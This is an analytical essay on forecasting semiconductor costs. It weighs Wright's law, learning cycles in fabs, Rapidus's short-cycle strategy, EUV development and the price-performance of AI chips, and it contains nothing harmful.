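Even within a generation, rising output may not be what makes costs fall. Lower costs can also raise output, because cheaper chips sell better. With the demand that Irwin and Klenow assume, a 20% price cut raises sales by about half. Anything that lowered costs, such as a laboratory discovery, would therefore increase cumulative output too.

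The problem is worst when an industry grows steadily. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate r, starting from x₀, Wright's law becomes:

cost = a × (x₀e^(rt))^(−b) = constant × e^(−brt)

Cost then falls over time at a steady rate of b × r. But if cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to output, plotting it against cumulative output still produces a perfect learning curve, with an exponent of b = m/r. Economists call this relation Sahal's identity, after a researcher who pointed it out in 1979.

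Suppose laboratory research alone makes a chip 20% cheaper every year. The learning rate that a forecaster would find depends entirely on how fast output happens to be growing:

| Annual growth in cumulative output | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

Nobody has learned anything from production in any of these cases. If growth in cumulative output later slows from 50% to 10% a year, the forecaster in the middle row will expect costs to fall by 5% a year, but costs will keep falling by 20%.

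Real industries often come close to this steady growth. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used past data on 62 technologies to test how well six formulas would have predicted later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a formula based on steady improvement over time did almost as well. Either formula is therefore useful for forecasting while growth continues, but the result gives little help to a government that wants to know whether paying for extra output will make chips cheaper.

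Ups and downs in production do little to separate the two explanations. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output varies much less than annual output. If production has grown by 20% a year for a long time, cumulative output is about six times the latest year's production. If the industry then makes 30% fewer chips than expected in one year, cumulative output is only 5% lower than it would have been. With b at 0.36, costs should end up about 2% higher, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy price data.

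Data on single generations of memory chips are a better test, because sales of each generation rise and fall within about five years. Irwin and Klenow checked their results by adding a time trend, which allows costs to change steadily regardless of output. The average learning rate fell only slightly, from 20% to 18%, but the rates for several generations changed much more. The rate for 1M chips fell from 18.4% to 1.3%, and the rate for 16M chips from 16% to 6.7%. The rate for 4M chips rose from 18.7% to 31.5%, but only because the trend implied that costs would otherwise have increased by about 17% a quarter, which is hard to believe. Irwin and Klenow also cite a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAMs after allowing for time and current output.

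Goldberg and colleagues address part of this problem with the quarter effect, which removes cost changes common to all suppliers and technologies. It does not remove improvements that come as a particular node ages. One of the variables they use to estimate learning is the number of quarters since a technology first appeared, which they apply only to suppliers that entered later. They have to assume that this time lowered late entrants' costs only by allowing experience to build up. If toolmakers were also improving their machines for that node during those quarters, the estimate of learning from other foundries' output would wrongly include some of the toolmakers' progress.

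Wartime production gives some idea of how much volume lowers costs, because governments order weapons to win a war, whether or not they have become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of American military production in the Second World War in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Nobody has shown that the same split applies to chips. If it did, output would account for half of the apparent exponent of 0.36, and an extra doubling of experience, beyond the usual growth, would cut costs by about 12% instead of 22%.

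Output may also be a proxy for work that engineers do on purpose. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) attributes the learning curve in chipmaking to deliberate efforts to raise yields. A fab could in principle increase those efforts without making more chips.

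## Design and process cycles as the unit of learning

If output lowers costs mainly by giving engineers chances to experiment, forecasters should count the experiments, much as McNerney and colleagues count attempts at improvement in their model.

How much engineers learn in a year then depends on how many experiments they run, how long each one takes, and how clearly it shows whether a change has helped:

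improvements found per year = (365 / days per cycle) × experiments per cycle × share of changes that help × chance of noticing that they help

Cost matters because it limits the number of experiments per cycle.

### One learning cycle in a fab

Suppose engineers developing a new process find that some of the thin metal lines connecting the transistors are broken. They suspect the etching step that cuts the channels for the metal.

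Engineers look for faults on a test chip, which is not sold to customers. It contains simple structures that each reveal one kind of fault, such as a long, snaking metal line. If no current gets through, the line is broken somewhere. Heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* notes that the first test runs of a process typically use small chips with simple cells of SRAM, the fast memory that sits beside the logic on a processor. SRAM is useful for this because its cells form a regular grid, so engineers can tell exactly which cell failed and examine it under a microscope.

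Wafers usually travel through a fab in lots of 25. The engineers split one lot into three groups and etch the first for the usual time, the second 5% longer and the third 10% longer. They treat the wafers identically in every other step, so if the groups differ, etch time is the likely reason.

Engineers can test part of the process without building whole chips. In a partial run, or short loop, they deposit one insulating layer, etch channels into it, fill the channels with metal and test the resulting lines. This might take a week or two. They measure the width and depth of the channels during the run and count the broken lines at the end.

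If the longer etch works, engineers still have to try it in the full process, because it may damage the layer below or leave too little room for the layer above. If it does either, they begin the cycle again.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, explain why so much of this work is trial and error. Engineers assemble a new process from modules, such as etching or implantation. They take some modules from the old process, develop others on machines they already have, and develop the rest on new machines whose quirks they also have to learn. Even the old modules can behave unexpectedly when combined with new ones. A manager told Appleyard and colleagues to expect at least one major problem in every new module.

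Chip designers have an easier time because they can simulate a circuit in hours and correct most mistakes before anyone makes a wafer. Only the mistakes that the simulation misses require another fabrication run. But the simulations rely on a process design kit, a foundry's rules and models describing how its transistors behave, and its numbers are provisional until the process engineers have settled the process.

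### Few rounds, many experiments

In the mid-1990s Appleyard and colleagues counted hundreds of operations in a chipmaking process, and today there are thousands. A full trip through the fab at 2nm typically takes 120 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Engineers who need the finished chip before deciding what to try next therefore get about three attempts a year.

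They make up for this by running many experiments at once. If a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month sets aside 5% for experiments, its engineers can start 40 experimental lots of 25 wafers a month, or 480 lots a year. These lots are expensive. Shilov (2026) reports in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* that Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2nm wafer. At that price a lot is worth about half a million dollars, although the fab's own cost is lower and a short loop costs much less.

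Parallel experiments are a good substitute for fast ones when the questions are independent. One team can work on etching while another works on implantation, and the fab can adopt both improvements. They are a poorer substitute when each experiment builds on the last. Say that engineers can afford 20 trials of a single step. Each trial raises the yield by a random amount that averages one percentage point (with an exponential distribution), and after each round they keep only the best result and build on it. If later rounds offer gains as large as the first, the expected totals are:

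| How engineers run the 20 trials | Expected gain in yield | Time at 120 days a round |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 20 | 3.6 points | 4 months |
| Two rounds of 10 | 5.9 points | 8 months |
| Four rounds of 5 | 9.1 points | 16 months |
| Twenty rounds of 1 | 20 points | 6.6 years |

Running all the trials at once gives the fastest progress per month but wastes most of them. Each wafer is put to better use if the trials run one by one, but the process would be obsolete before the engineers finished. If a round took 50 days instead of 120, they could complete four rounds of five trials in under seven months. A shorter cycle therefore lets a chipmaker learn more from each experimental wafer, which matters most to a company with few to spare.

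In practice, gains shrink as a process matures, so the advantage of many rounds is smaller than in the table.

### Noise

Engineers also have to be able to tell whether a change is an improvement. Yields vary from wafer to wafer for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, and this noise can hide a real gain or make it look like there is one when there isn't.

Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated how seriously noise hampered learning in five fabs. Bohn used detailed yield data from each fab to simulate the same controlled experiment in all five, repeatedly drawing samples from the real wafers and adding a known improvement. In four of the five, engineers would have missed a three percent yield improvement more than a fifth of the time. Noise levels differed greatly between the fabs, so equally skilled engineers running the same number of experiments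 would have learned at different rates.

The obvious remedy is to use more wafers, but Bohn found this either expensive or ineffective. The number of wafers needed grows with the square of the noise. The following figures are for an experiment that compares two equal groups of wafers and has an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain in yield, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Standard deviation of yield between wafers | Wafers needed | Value at $20,000 a wafer |
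|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 22 | $440,000 |
| 5 points | 88 | $1.8 million |
| 10 points | 350 | $7 million |

An experiment that takes one lot in a low-noise fab can take fourteen in a noisy one. Splitting a lot between treatments helps because wafers in the same lot share much of the same noise, but it can't remove the differences within the lot.

Bohn ran simulations and did not observe how quickly the five fabs improved. The result still undermines any forecast that treats one wafer, or even one experiment, as a fixed amount of experience. It also suggests that learning is hardest at the start of a new process, when engineers have not yet brought the machines under control and most need answers.

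### Deliberate effort and the move to production

Better evidence that experiments drive yields comes from data that the University of California, Berkeley, collected from fabs around the world. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Hatch and Mowery, uses such data to track defects in new processes over time. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarize, defects fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organized problem-solving, so the learning curve was not just an automatic result of production volume. This helped most with defects that occur when a step drifts outside its tolerances, the main problem in a new process.

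Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process slowed learning on the older ones in the same fab, because engineers were needed to debug the new one. Cumulative output of the older chips kept growing, so Wright's law does not predict the slowdown. The slowdown is expected if learning depends on the number of experiments, because fewer engineers were left to run experiments on the older processes.

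Hatch and Mowery also found that engineers lose some of what they have learned when they move a process from development to manufacturing, because some of that knowledge applies only to the machines and conditions where they learned it. Companies did better when they had a dedicated development fab, when it was close to the production fab, and when the two had identical equipment. These findings from many companies agree with Intel's experience with Copy Exactly.

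Chipmakers could reduce the loss by waiting until they understand a process well, but waiting is expensive. Appleyard and colleagues calculated what poor yields and late entry cost for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips, assuming that each wafer cost $1,000 to process. A chip cost about $15 before yield losses, and one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per chip than the producer with the best yields. But arriving late usually cost more than starting with poor yields, because the price of a new memory chip drops so quickly. Companies therefore have good reason to begin production with a process they only partly understand and finish the experiments in the production fab.

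Fabs that began with very high defect rates found it hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. If every fab learned the same amount from each chip it made, these fabs should have caught up as their output grew.

The Berkeley data also show a limit to the argument. Large differences between companies remained even after Hatch and Mowery allowed for volume, engineering effort and how companies organized development. Some companies presumably ran better experiments than others, but a count of experiments would not capture differences in quality.

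### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus has built its business plan around shorter cycles. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and the Japanese government is its largest shareholder. It has one fab, in Chitose, Hokkaido.

Most fabs have some machines that treat many wafers together, such as furnaces that heat a large batch for hours. Batches are efficient for production but awkward for experiments, since every wafer in the furnace gets the same treatment. Suppose a furnace heats 100 wafers in five hours, while a single-wafer machine takes ten minutes for each. In production the furnace is more than three times as fast, at 20 wafers an hour against six. But to compare five temperatures, engineers need five furnace runs, or 25 hours, while the single-wafer machine can finish in 50 minutes. With a single-wafer machine, wafers also don't have to wait for a batch to fill.

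Rapidus uses single-wafer machines for every step that forms the transistors and wiring. The company said in a statement quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Rapidus rising* that it can change how it processes one wafer, inspect the result and, if the change works, apply it to all later wafers. It also collects data on each wafer and uses them to train AI models to find ways to raise yields. Single-wafer processing lowers output per machine and requires more complex, costlier equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

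Van Gerven reports that Rapidus promises to cut the 120-day cycle to 50 days, and to 15 for urgent lots. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says that reaching a commercial yield on an advanced node now takes about a year after designers hand over a chip, compared with three to six months on mature nodes, and that Rapidus is aiming for the same three to six months. Some of the evidence for such targets comes from a paper published in 2000, whose simulations showed single-wafer processing shortening cycles by 40 to 60%. Ishimaru (2024), a Rapidus executive, presented them in the talk *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

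Rapidus's early results looked good. It had working 2nm transistors in July 2025, 12 days after starting its first lot, according to Converge Digest. Twelve days is much less than a full cycle because engineers can test a transistor long before they have built all the wiring above it. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) reported that the company would not disclose how many of the chips worked. In April 2026, Japan's economy ministry (METI) judged the 2nm research to be on schedule in its progress report, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026).

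Rapidus needed to make SRAM memory cells reliably by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule, but had still not produced usable SRAM in November, according to unnamed sources in a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). An advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of these cells. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) explains that turning working transistors into working memory seems to be considerably harder than making the transistors. In December the company postponed full production of its high-end AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, though it still plans to start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028. A Rapidus executive attributed the delay to customers who keep asking for more, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

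About 500 days passed between the first lot and the November reports, enough for ten cycles of 50 days or four of 120. Rapidus hasn't published its actual cycle times, so it is unclear whether it has yet to achieve the short cycles it promised or whether around ten rounds were not enough.

The comparison with TSMC is also unfair in that Rapidus had no earlier node to build on. It sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn IBM's 2nm process, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). Development and production were thus on different continents, which should, going by Hatch and Mowery's results, cause the greatest loss of knowledge. TSMC also eases the start of a node by making less demanding products first and adding harder ones later, as 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026) points out, whereas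 Rapidus had meant to launch both at once.

Rapidus has shown that a company can get a first result quickly. But by July 2026 it had not published yields that others could compare with TSMC's at the same process age, so it was still unclear whether short cycles raise yields faster.

### The move to two-year nodes

Across the industry, chipmakers introduced a new node about every three years until the mid-1990s. They then introduced the 250 nm node a year earlier than their joint plan required, and the 180 nm and 130 nm nodes followed at two-year intervals. Chip prices fell faster even though fabs were becoming more expensive throughout, which is evidence against the idea that costly factories slow progress.

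Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, worked out how much of a difference the shorter interval should have made, starting from an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area per chip) / components per chip

Flamm assumed that processing cost per area of good silicon stayed constant, because rising yields roughly offset the rising cost of wafers. In memory chips, each node put four times as many components on a chip that was only about 1.4 times as large. The cost per component therefore fell to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous level. That is a decline of 41% a year if spread over two years, or 30% a year if spread over three, which matches the actual average from 1974 to 1995.

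Actual prices, adjusted for quality, fell much faster than that:

| Product | Before the end of 1995 | After the end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 12% a year (from 1991) | 64% a year (to 1998) |
| Intel microprocessors | 47% a year (from 1993) | 62% a year (to 1999) |

The increase in the annual rate of price decline from 30% to 41% accounts for about a third of the full increase, from 30% to a little over 60%. Flamm attributed the rest to temporary causes, including swings in demand, stiffer competition and shorter product lives. He predicted that declines would settle at somewhat over 40% a year. At least for DRAM, the comparison with the early 1990s exaggerates the change further, because trade disputes and a boom in personal computers had kept prices unusually high.

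Competition complicates the test because it may have had two effects. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits it with shortening the product cycle. Competition can also reduce profit margins, which lowers prices even without any learning. Flamm mentions the rise of Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers but also gives planning some credit. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, made faster introduction of new technology a goal in the early 1990s. At about the same time, the industry began publishing roadmaps showing hundreds of suppliers which machines and materials it would need, and when.

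Estimates of the price decline also differ. Issues in Science and Technology puts the decline in microprocessor prices after the change at over 90% a year, far more than the 62% in Flamm's data. Much of this gap may come from a difference in units, since economists who study growth often report logarithmic rates, and a logarithmic decline of 90% a year is an ordinary decline of about 59%.

Faster experiments alone do not account for even the part that the shorter interval explains. If a full trip through the fab took two months at the time, engineers had 18 consecutive rounds to prepare a node on the old schedule and only 12 on the new one, yet each node still shrank features by about as much as before. Engineers must have done more in parallel, started earlier or had more help. A company can shorten the interval between nodes, which measures how often results reach the market, without shortening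 any single experiment.

### Learning at the equipment makers

Other companies also contributed to the improvement in chips. Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, measured how fast processors ran standard software, which avoided the problems with prices. Between 1971 and 2008, Intel adopted 14 generations of manufacturing equipment, and the size of a transistor fell by a factor of 222. In Pillai's model, a chipmaker upgrades its equipment when that equipment falls a certain distance behind the best available. Performance growth depends on how quickly toolmakers improve their machines and how well chip designers turn extra transistors into speed.

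Performance grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, by 50% from 1990 to 2000, and by 23% from 2001 to 2008. Pillai attributes the acceleration to toolmakers, who began releasing better machines more often, and the slowdown to design. Intel had improved one basic design from the Pentium to the Pentium 4, until the chips produced too much heat. Designers then put several processors on a chip, which made less effective use of the extra transistors.

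The data after 2000 are especially informative because process and design stopped advancing together. Chipmakers kept adopting new equipment, which still arrived at the faster pace, but performance grew less than half as fast as in the 1990s, a slowdown that a count of process cycles alone would not show.

Pillai's results also mean that some of the most important learning cycles took place outside the chipmakers' fabs, at companies such as ASML, Nikon and Applied Materials. Pillai inferred these companies' rate of innovation from when chipmakers adopted new machines, rather than by observing the companies' experiments. If the inference is right, counting only a chipmaker's own output, factories or experiments leaves out some of the experience behind its chips.

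### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The most important of these machines, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, took decades to develop. They print patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm in the previous generation. Researchers in Japan printed the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, but chipmakers began using it in volume production only around 2019.

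Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. Producing the light was harder still. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each into a plasma that emits EUV light. Around 2011, the light sources in prototype machines produced about 10 watts, and chipmakers needed about 250 to expose wafers fast enough to be worth the cost. ASML didn't reach 250 watts until about 2017.

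Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography fits poorly with the view that chips improve because design and process cycles are short. The machines were few, enormous and expensive, and a new version took years. EUV was a lumpy technology by any of the usual measures, yet the smallest features on today's chips depend on it.

Engineers did work in short cycles on parts of the machine. They could try a new droplet generator or mirror coating in days or weeks without building a whole new scanner. A defender could cite these cycles, but that would be like calling a nuclear reactor granular because of its fuel pellets. The short cycles improved the parts, but nobody could tell whether EUV would work in a fab until someone had put all the parts together and run wafers through them. A forecaster who counted droplet experiments in 2005 could not have told from the count that production was still 14 years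 away.

A better answer is that while EUV was late, chipmakers kept shrinking features with the older light by printing a single layer in several passes. They could also draw on other long projects, such as new materials and transistor shapes, that had started at different times. If an industry begins a 20-year project every two years, after the first 20 years one will finish every two years. New nodes can therefore arrive steadily even when the cycles behind them are very slow, as long as there are enough cycles and some succeed.

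Once EUV worked, it spread quickly. Compared with a 7nm process, a 5nm process uses 3.5 times as many EUV masks and a 3nm process uses 6.5 times as many, according to Ishimaru's figures. A newcomer can now buy an EUV scanner. Rapidus received its first in December 2024 and exposed a wafer with it less than four months later, according to Tom's Hardware. But Rapidus's trouble with SRAM shows that much process knowledge does not come with the machine.

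### Rising research effort

The number of people doing this parallel work may explain the progress better than the structure of their experiments does. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law. It divides total research spending at chipmakers and equipment companies by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, fell by about 7% a year.

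On this evidence, the learning cycle required more research effort over time. There were about 21 or 22 doublings over the period, and each took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. If cycles had become more productive, the industry could have kept up the pace with a stable workforce.

But effort alone doesn't explain why chips improved so much faster than other things. Bloom and colleagues found that research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, an increase similar to that for chips. Yet yields per acre kept rising by only around 2% a year, while transistor counts rose by about 35%. Slower cycles could explain the difference, because plant breeders have to wait for plants to grow. But breeders also have nothing like the advantage that chipmakers get from shrinking a transistor, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

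Effort and cycles are also less distinct than the objection implies, because research money buys experiments. Research spending in Bloom and colleagues' data could have grown because engineers ran more experiments for each doubling, or because each experiment became more expensive as processes went from hundreds of steps to thousands. Spending data don't show which happened. Cheaper or clearer experiments would speed up progress a great deal in the second case and less in the first.

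A forecaster who counts learning cycles also has to consider who will pay for them. If the number of researchers stopped growing and each doubling still required 14% more work than the last, the next doubling would take about 2.3 years instead of two, and the fourth would take 3.4 years.

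## Forecasting the performance and price of AI chips

AI chips are a useful test of the candidate units because their performance, price and output have changed quickly in the past few years. The main quantity to forecast is price-performance, measured as computation per second per dollar of hardware.

A forecaster who counts chips expects price-performance to rise steadily with cumulative output, and to rise more slowly when output growth slows. One who counts factories expects a new fab to have almost no direct effect on price-performance, since it matters only through its capital cost, which was about $250 per working AI die in the Texas fab example. One who counts learning cycles expects price-performance to jump when designers release a new chip or a foundry introduces a new node, and to change little in between, however many chips the fab makes.

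### Measured trends

Epoch AI, a research group, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as faster.

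Other measures give different rates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, compares successive generations of chips instead of what people bought, and finds slower improvement over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only Nvidia's data-centre chips.

| Measure | Source | Annual growth | Years to double |
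|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 |
| Performance per dollar between generations, since the early 2010s | Epoch AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| Performance per chip, since 2015 | Epoch AI | 60% | 1.5 |
| 16-bit performance per Nvidia chip, to 2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.4 |
| Memory size and bandwidth per Nvidia chip, to 2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 3.3–3.4 |
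| Computation per watt, leading chips | Epoch AI | 40% | 2.1 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the price of an Nvidia chip doubled about every five years. Together with the 16-bit trend, this implies that performance per dollar doubled about every two years. They note that some earlier studies put 16-bit growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower, partly because they heavily weighted chips that few people use. The trend in energy efficiency is also uncertain. Epoch AI's overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year implies about two years, and Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives that shorter figure.

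The 49% is an average of very uneven growth. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Spending on AI chips rose in every quarter of 2023 and 2024, so a forecaster who counts chips would not have expected the slow growth before mid-2024.

Based on Epoch AI's estimates of prices and spending, cumulative sales of Nvidia's previous generation of chips, the H100 and H200, rose nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 2.3 doublings. A learning rate of 22% would have cut their cost by 43%, but their price fell by about 18% after inflation. Buyers who switched to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, got 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. This is only a rough test, because prices can stay high while costs fall, and because TSMC had already made many other chips on similar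 processes. Still, most of the recent improvement in performance per dollar clearly came from new chips rather than lower prices for old ones.

Defenders of Wright's law can measure experience by counting computation instead of chips, but a better chip also inflates that measure, which is the flaw described earlier for transistor counts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold per quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the cumulative total grows as fast, it doubles 1.3 times a year, and the 49% trend corresponds to a learning rate of 26%. The same flaw affects a similar fit by SemiWiki, an industry website, which reports that the price of a transistor has followed a single learning curve since 1954 and was falling by about 32% a year in 2019.

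### Where the gains came from

Whether the trend can continue depends on its causes. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, found that the peak performance of the company's chips on AI calculations rose about 5,000-fold from 2012 to 2024. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) divides the gain into five factors, which multiply to 4,800. The last column gives each factor's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

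| Source of the gain | Factor over 12 years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% |
| Larger dies | 2 | 8% |
| Skipping zeros in the data | 2 | 8% |

The largest factor, the use of shorter numbers, is nearly exhausted. In 2012 the chips used 32-bit numbers, and Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers need much smaller multiplying circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Designers can halve the length only twice more before they reach a single bit, and AI models may not work well with so little precision. Epoch AI concludes in its overview that chipmakers have taken most of the easy gains, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call further reductions implausible.

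The gain from larger instructions is also mostly one-time. A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction before it does any arithmetic. For a single multiplication and addition, this overhead took 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers, which cuts the overhead to 16% of the arithmetic's energy. Eliminating the rest would save only another 14% of the total energy.

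Designers can keep raising a chip's performance by adding silicon, but the extra silicon costs money. A lithography machine can't print a die much larger than 800 mm² in one exposure, so the B200, a Blackwell chip, joins two dies of about that size in one package. Using four dies would double its performance again but also roughly double its manufacturing cost, so price-performance would hardly change.

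The manufacturing process is the most repeatable source of improvement in the table, since foundries are still developing new nodes. But it contributed only a threefold gain in 12 years, or about 10% a year. Dally's breakdown probably understates the contribution of denser transistors, because the number of transistors per chip rose about thirtyfold over the same period, from 7 billion to 208 billion. The circuits for block arithmetic would have taken up far more silicon on a 2012 process.

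The table omits memory because it doesn't affect peak arithmetic, but memory often determines how fast a chip runs in practice. The H200 uses the same die as the H100 with more and faster memory, and it runs one large language model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Trends in peak performance may therefore understate recent progress. Designers can repeat this kind of improvement by attaching more memory, but buyers pay for it each time.

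Dally is more optimistic than this list suggests and expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, better ways of skipping zeros and less movement of data. Earlier chip designers might also have thought they had used up the obvious ideas. But a forecast that relies on such gains has to assume new inventions, whereas the step from 32 bits to 16 to 8 could be foreseen.

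### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Under Moore's law, transistors used to get cheaper with each node, even if designers had no new ideas. Much evidence suggests that this has stopped, but there is less agreement about when. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, in which the cost per transistor has been flat since the 28 nm node of 2012. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) puts the turning point much later. In its model of a large AI die, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, the node that follows 2 nm at TSMC. Bajarin estimated many of the inputs and is more confident that the cost is rising than about how high it will go.

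Wafer prices provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on Nvidia's current 4nm process costs $17,000. A wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000 at 3nm and about $30,000 at 2nm, according to the supply-chain sources in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025).

The gain in density depends on what is on the chip, because memory cells and analog circuits shrink less than logic. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* gives an increase of about 1.3 times from 5nm to 3nm for a chip that is half logic, while TSMC advertises 1.6 times for logic alone. From 3nm to 2nm, Tom's Hardware lists 1.15 times for the mixed chip and up to 1.2 times for logic. If 4nm is about as dense as 5nm, from which TSMC derived it, the price per transistor changes as follows:

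| Step | Wafer price | Mixed chip | Logic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4nm to 3nm | +53% | +18% | −4% |
| 3nm to 2nm | +15% | 0% | −4% |
| Both steps | +76% | +18% | −8% |

Neither column looks like the old Moore's law, under which the price per transistor would have fallen by at least half over two nodes. The timing of the price changes is sensitive to the price of a 3nm wafer, which is uncertain. TrendForce also cites a report that a 3nm wafer costs only $20,000. At that price, a transistor on the mixed chip gets 10% cheaper at 3nm and then 30% more expensive at 2nm, which is closer to Bajarin's account.

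AI chips have so far kept improving even though transistors have stopped getting cheaper. If Shah is right, the stall began before Nvidia released the P100 in 2016, yet the GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did. Nearly all of that gain would then have come from better use of transistors, including the changes that designers can't repeat.

New nodes also continue to reduce power use. According to figures from AnandTech and TSMC, a chip running at the same speed uses about 34% less power at 3nm than at 5nm. An improved version of 2nm cuts power by another 36%, and A16 cuts it by a further 15 to 20%, for a total reduction of about 65%. A company that can't get enough electricity may therefore want the newest node even if each transistor costs more.

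### Manufacturing cost and selling price

These wafer prices are what TSMC charges, which can rise while its own costs fall. In November 2025 TrendForce reported that TSMC was telling customers to expect four years of increases on its advanced nodes, averaging 3 to 5% a year. Demand then pushed the increases higher. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) put the rise for 2027 at 5 to 10%, plus another 10 to 15% for customers who want more high-performance chip capacity than they originally ordered. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* reported in August 2026 that the price of some 3nm wafers had already risen by as much as 15%.

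Scarcity is a more likely explanation for these rising prices than TSMC getting worse at making wafers with practice, which is what fitting Wright's law to them would imply. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 68% in July 2026. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, joked that he envied the memory companies' 86%.

Scarcity affects the price of the finished chip even more. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, which implies a price of around $32,000. The $6,400 production cost includes about $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for packaging. The two logic dies account for less than 15%. At $17,000 a wafer, with 63 dies per wafer and a yield of 60%, each good die costs $450, or $900 for the pair.

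If the cost of these dies doubled, the B200 would cost $900, or 14%, more to make. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, the chip's price would rise by less than 3%. Cost per transistor, which Moore's law was originally about, therefore has little direct influence on what AI companies now pay. Memory matters more. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs across the major AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The parts whose cost falls slowly come to make up most of the total cost, as in the component models that Ouassou and colleagues describe.

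Profit margins matter most in forecasting the price-performance of AI chips. If competition cut Nvidia's margin on the B200 from 80% to 60%, the price would drop from $32,000 to $16,000. Price-performance would double, as it does in 1.7 years on the recent trend, even if nobody learned to make better or cheaper chips. Google's chips give an idea of the size of this effect. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges customers.

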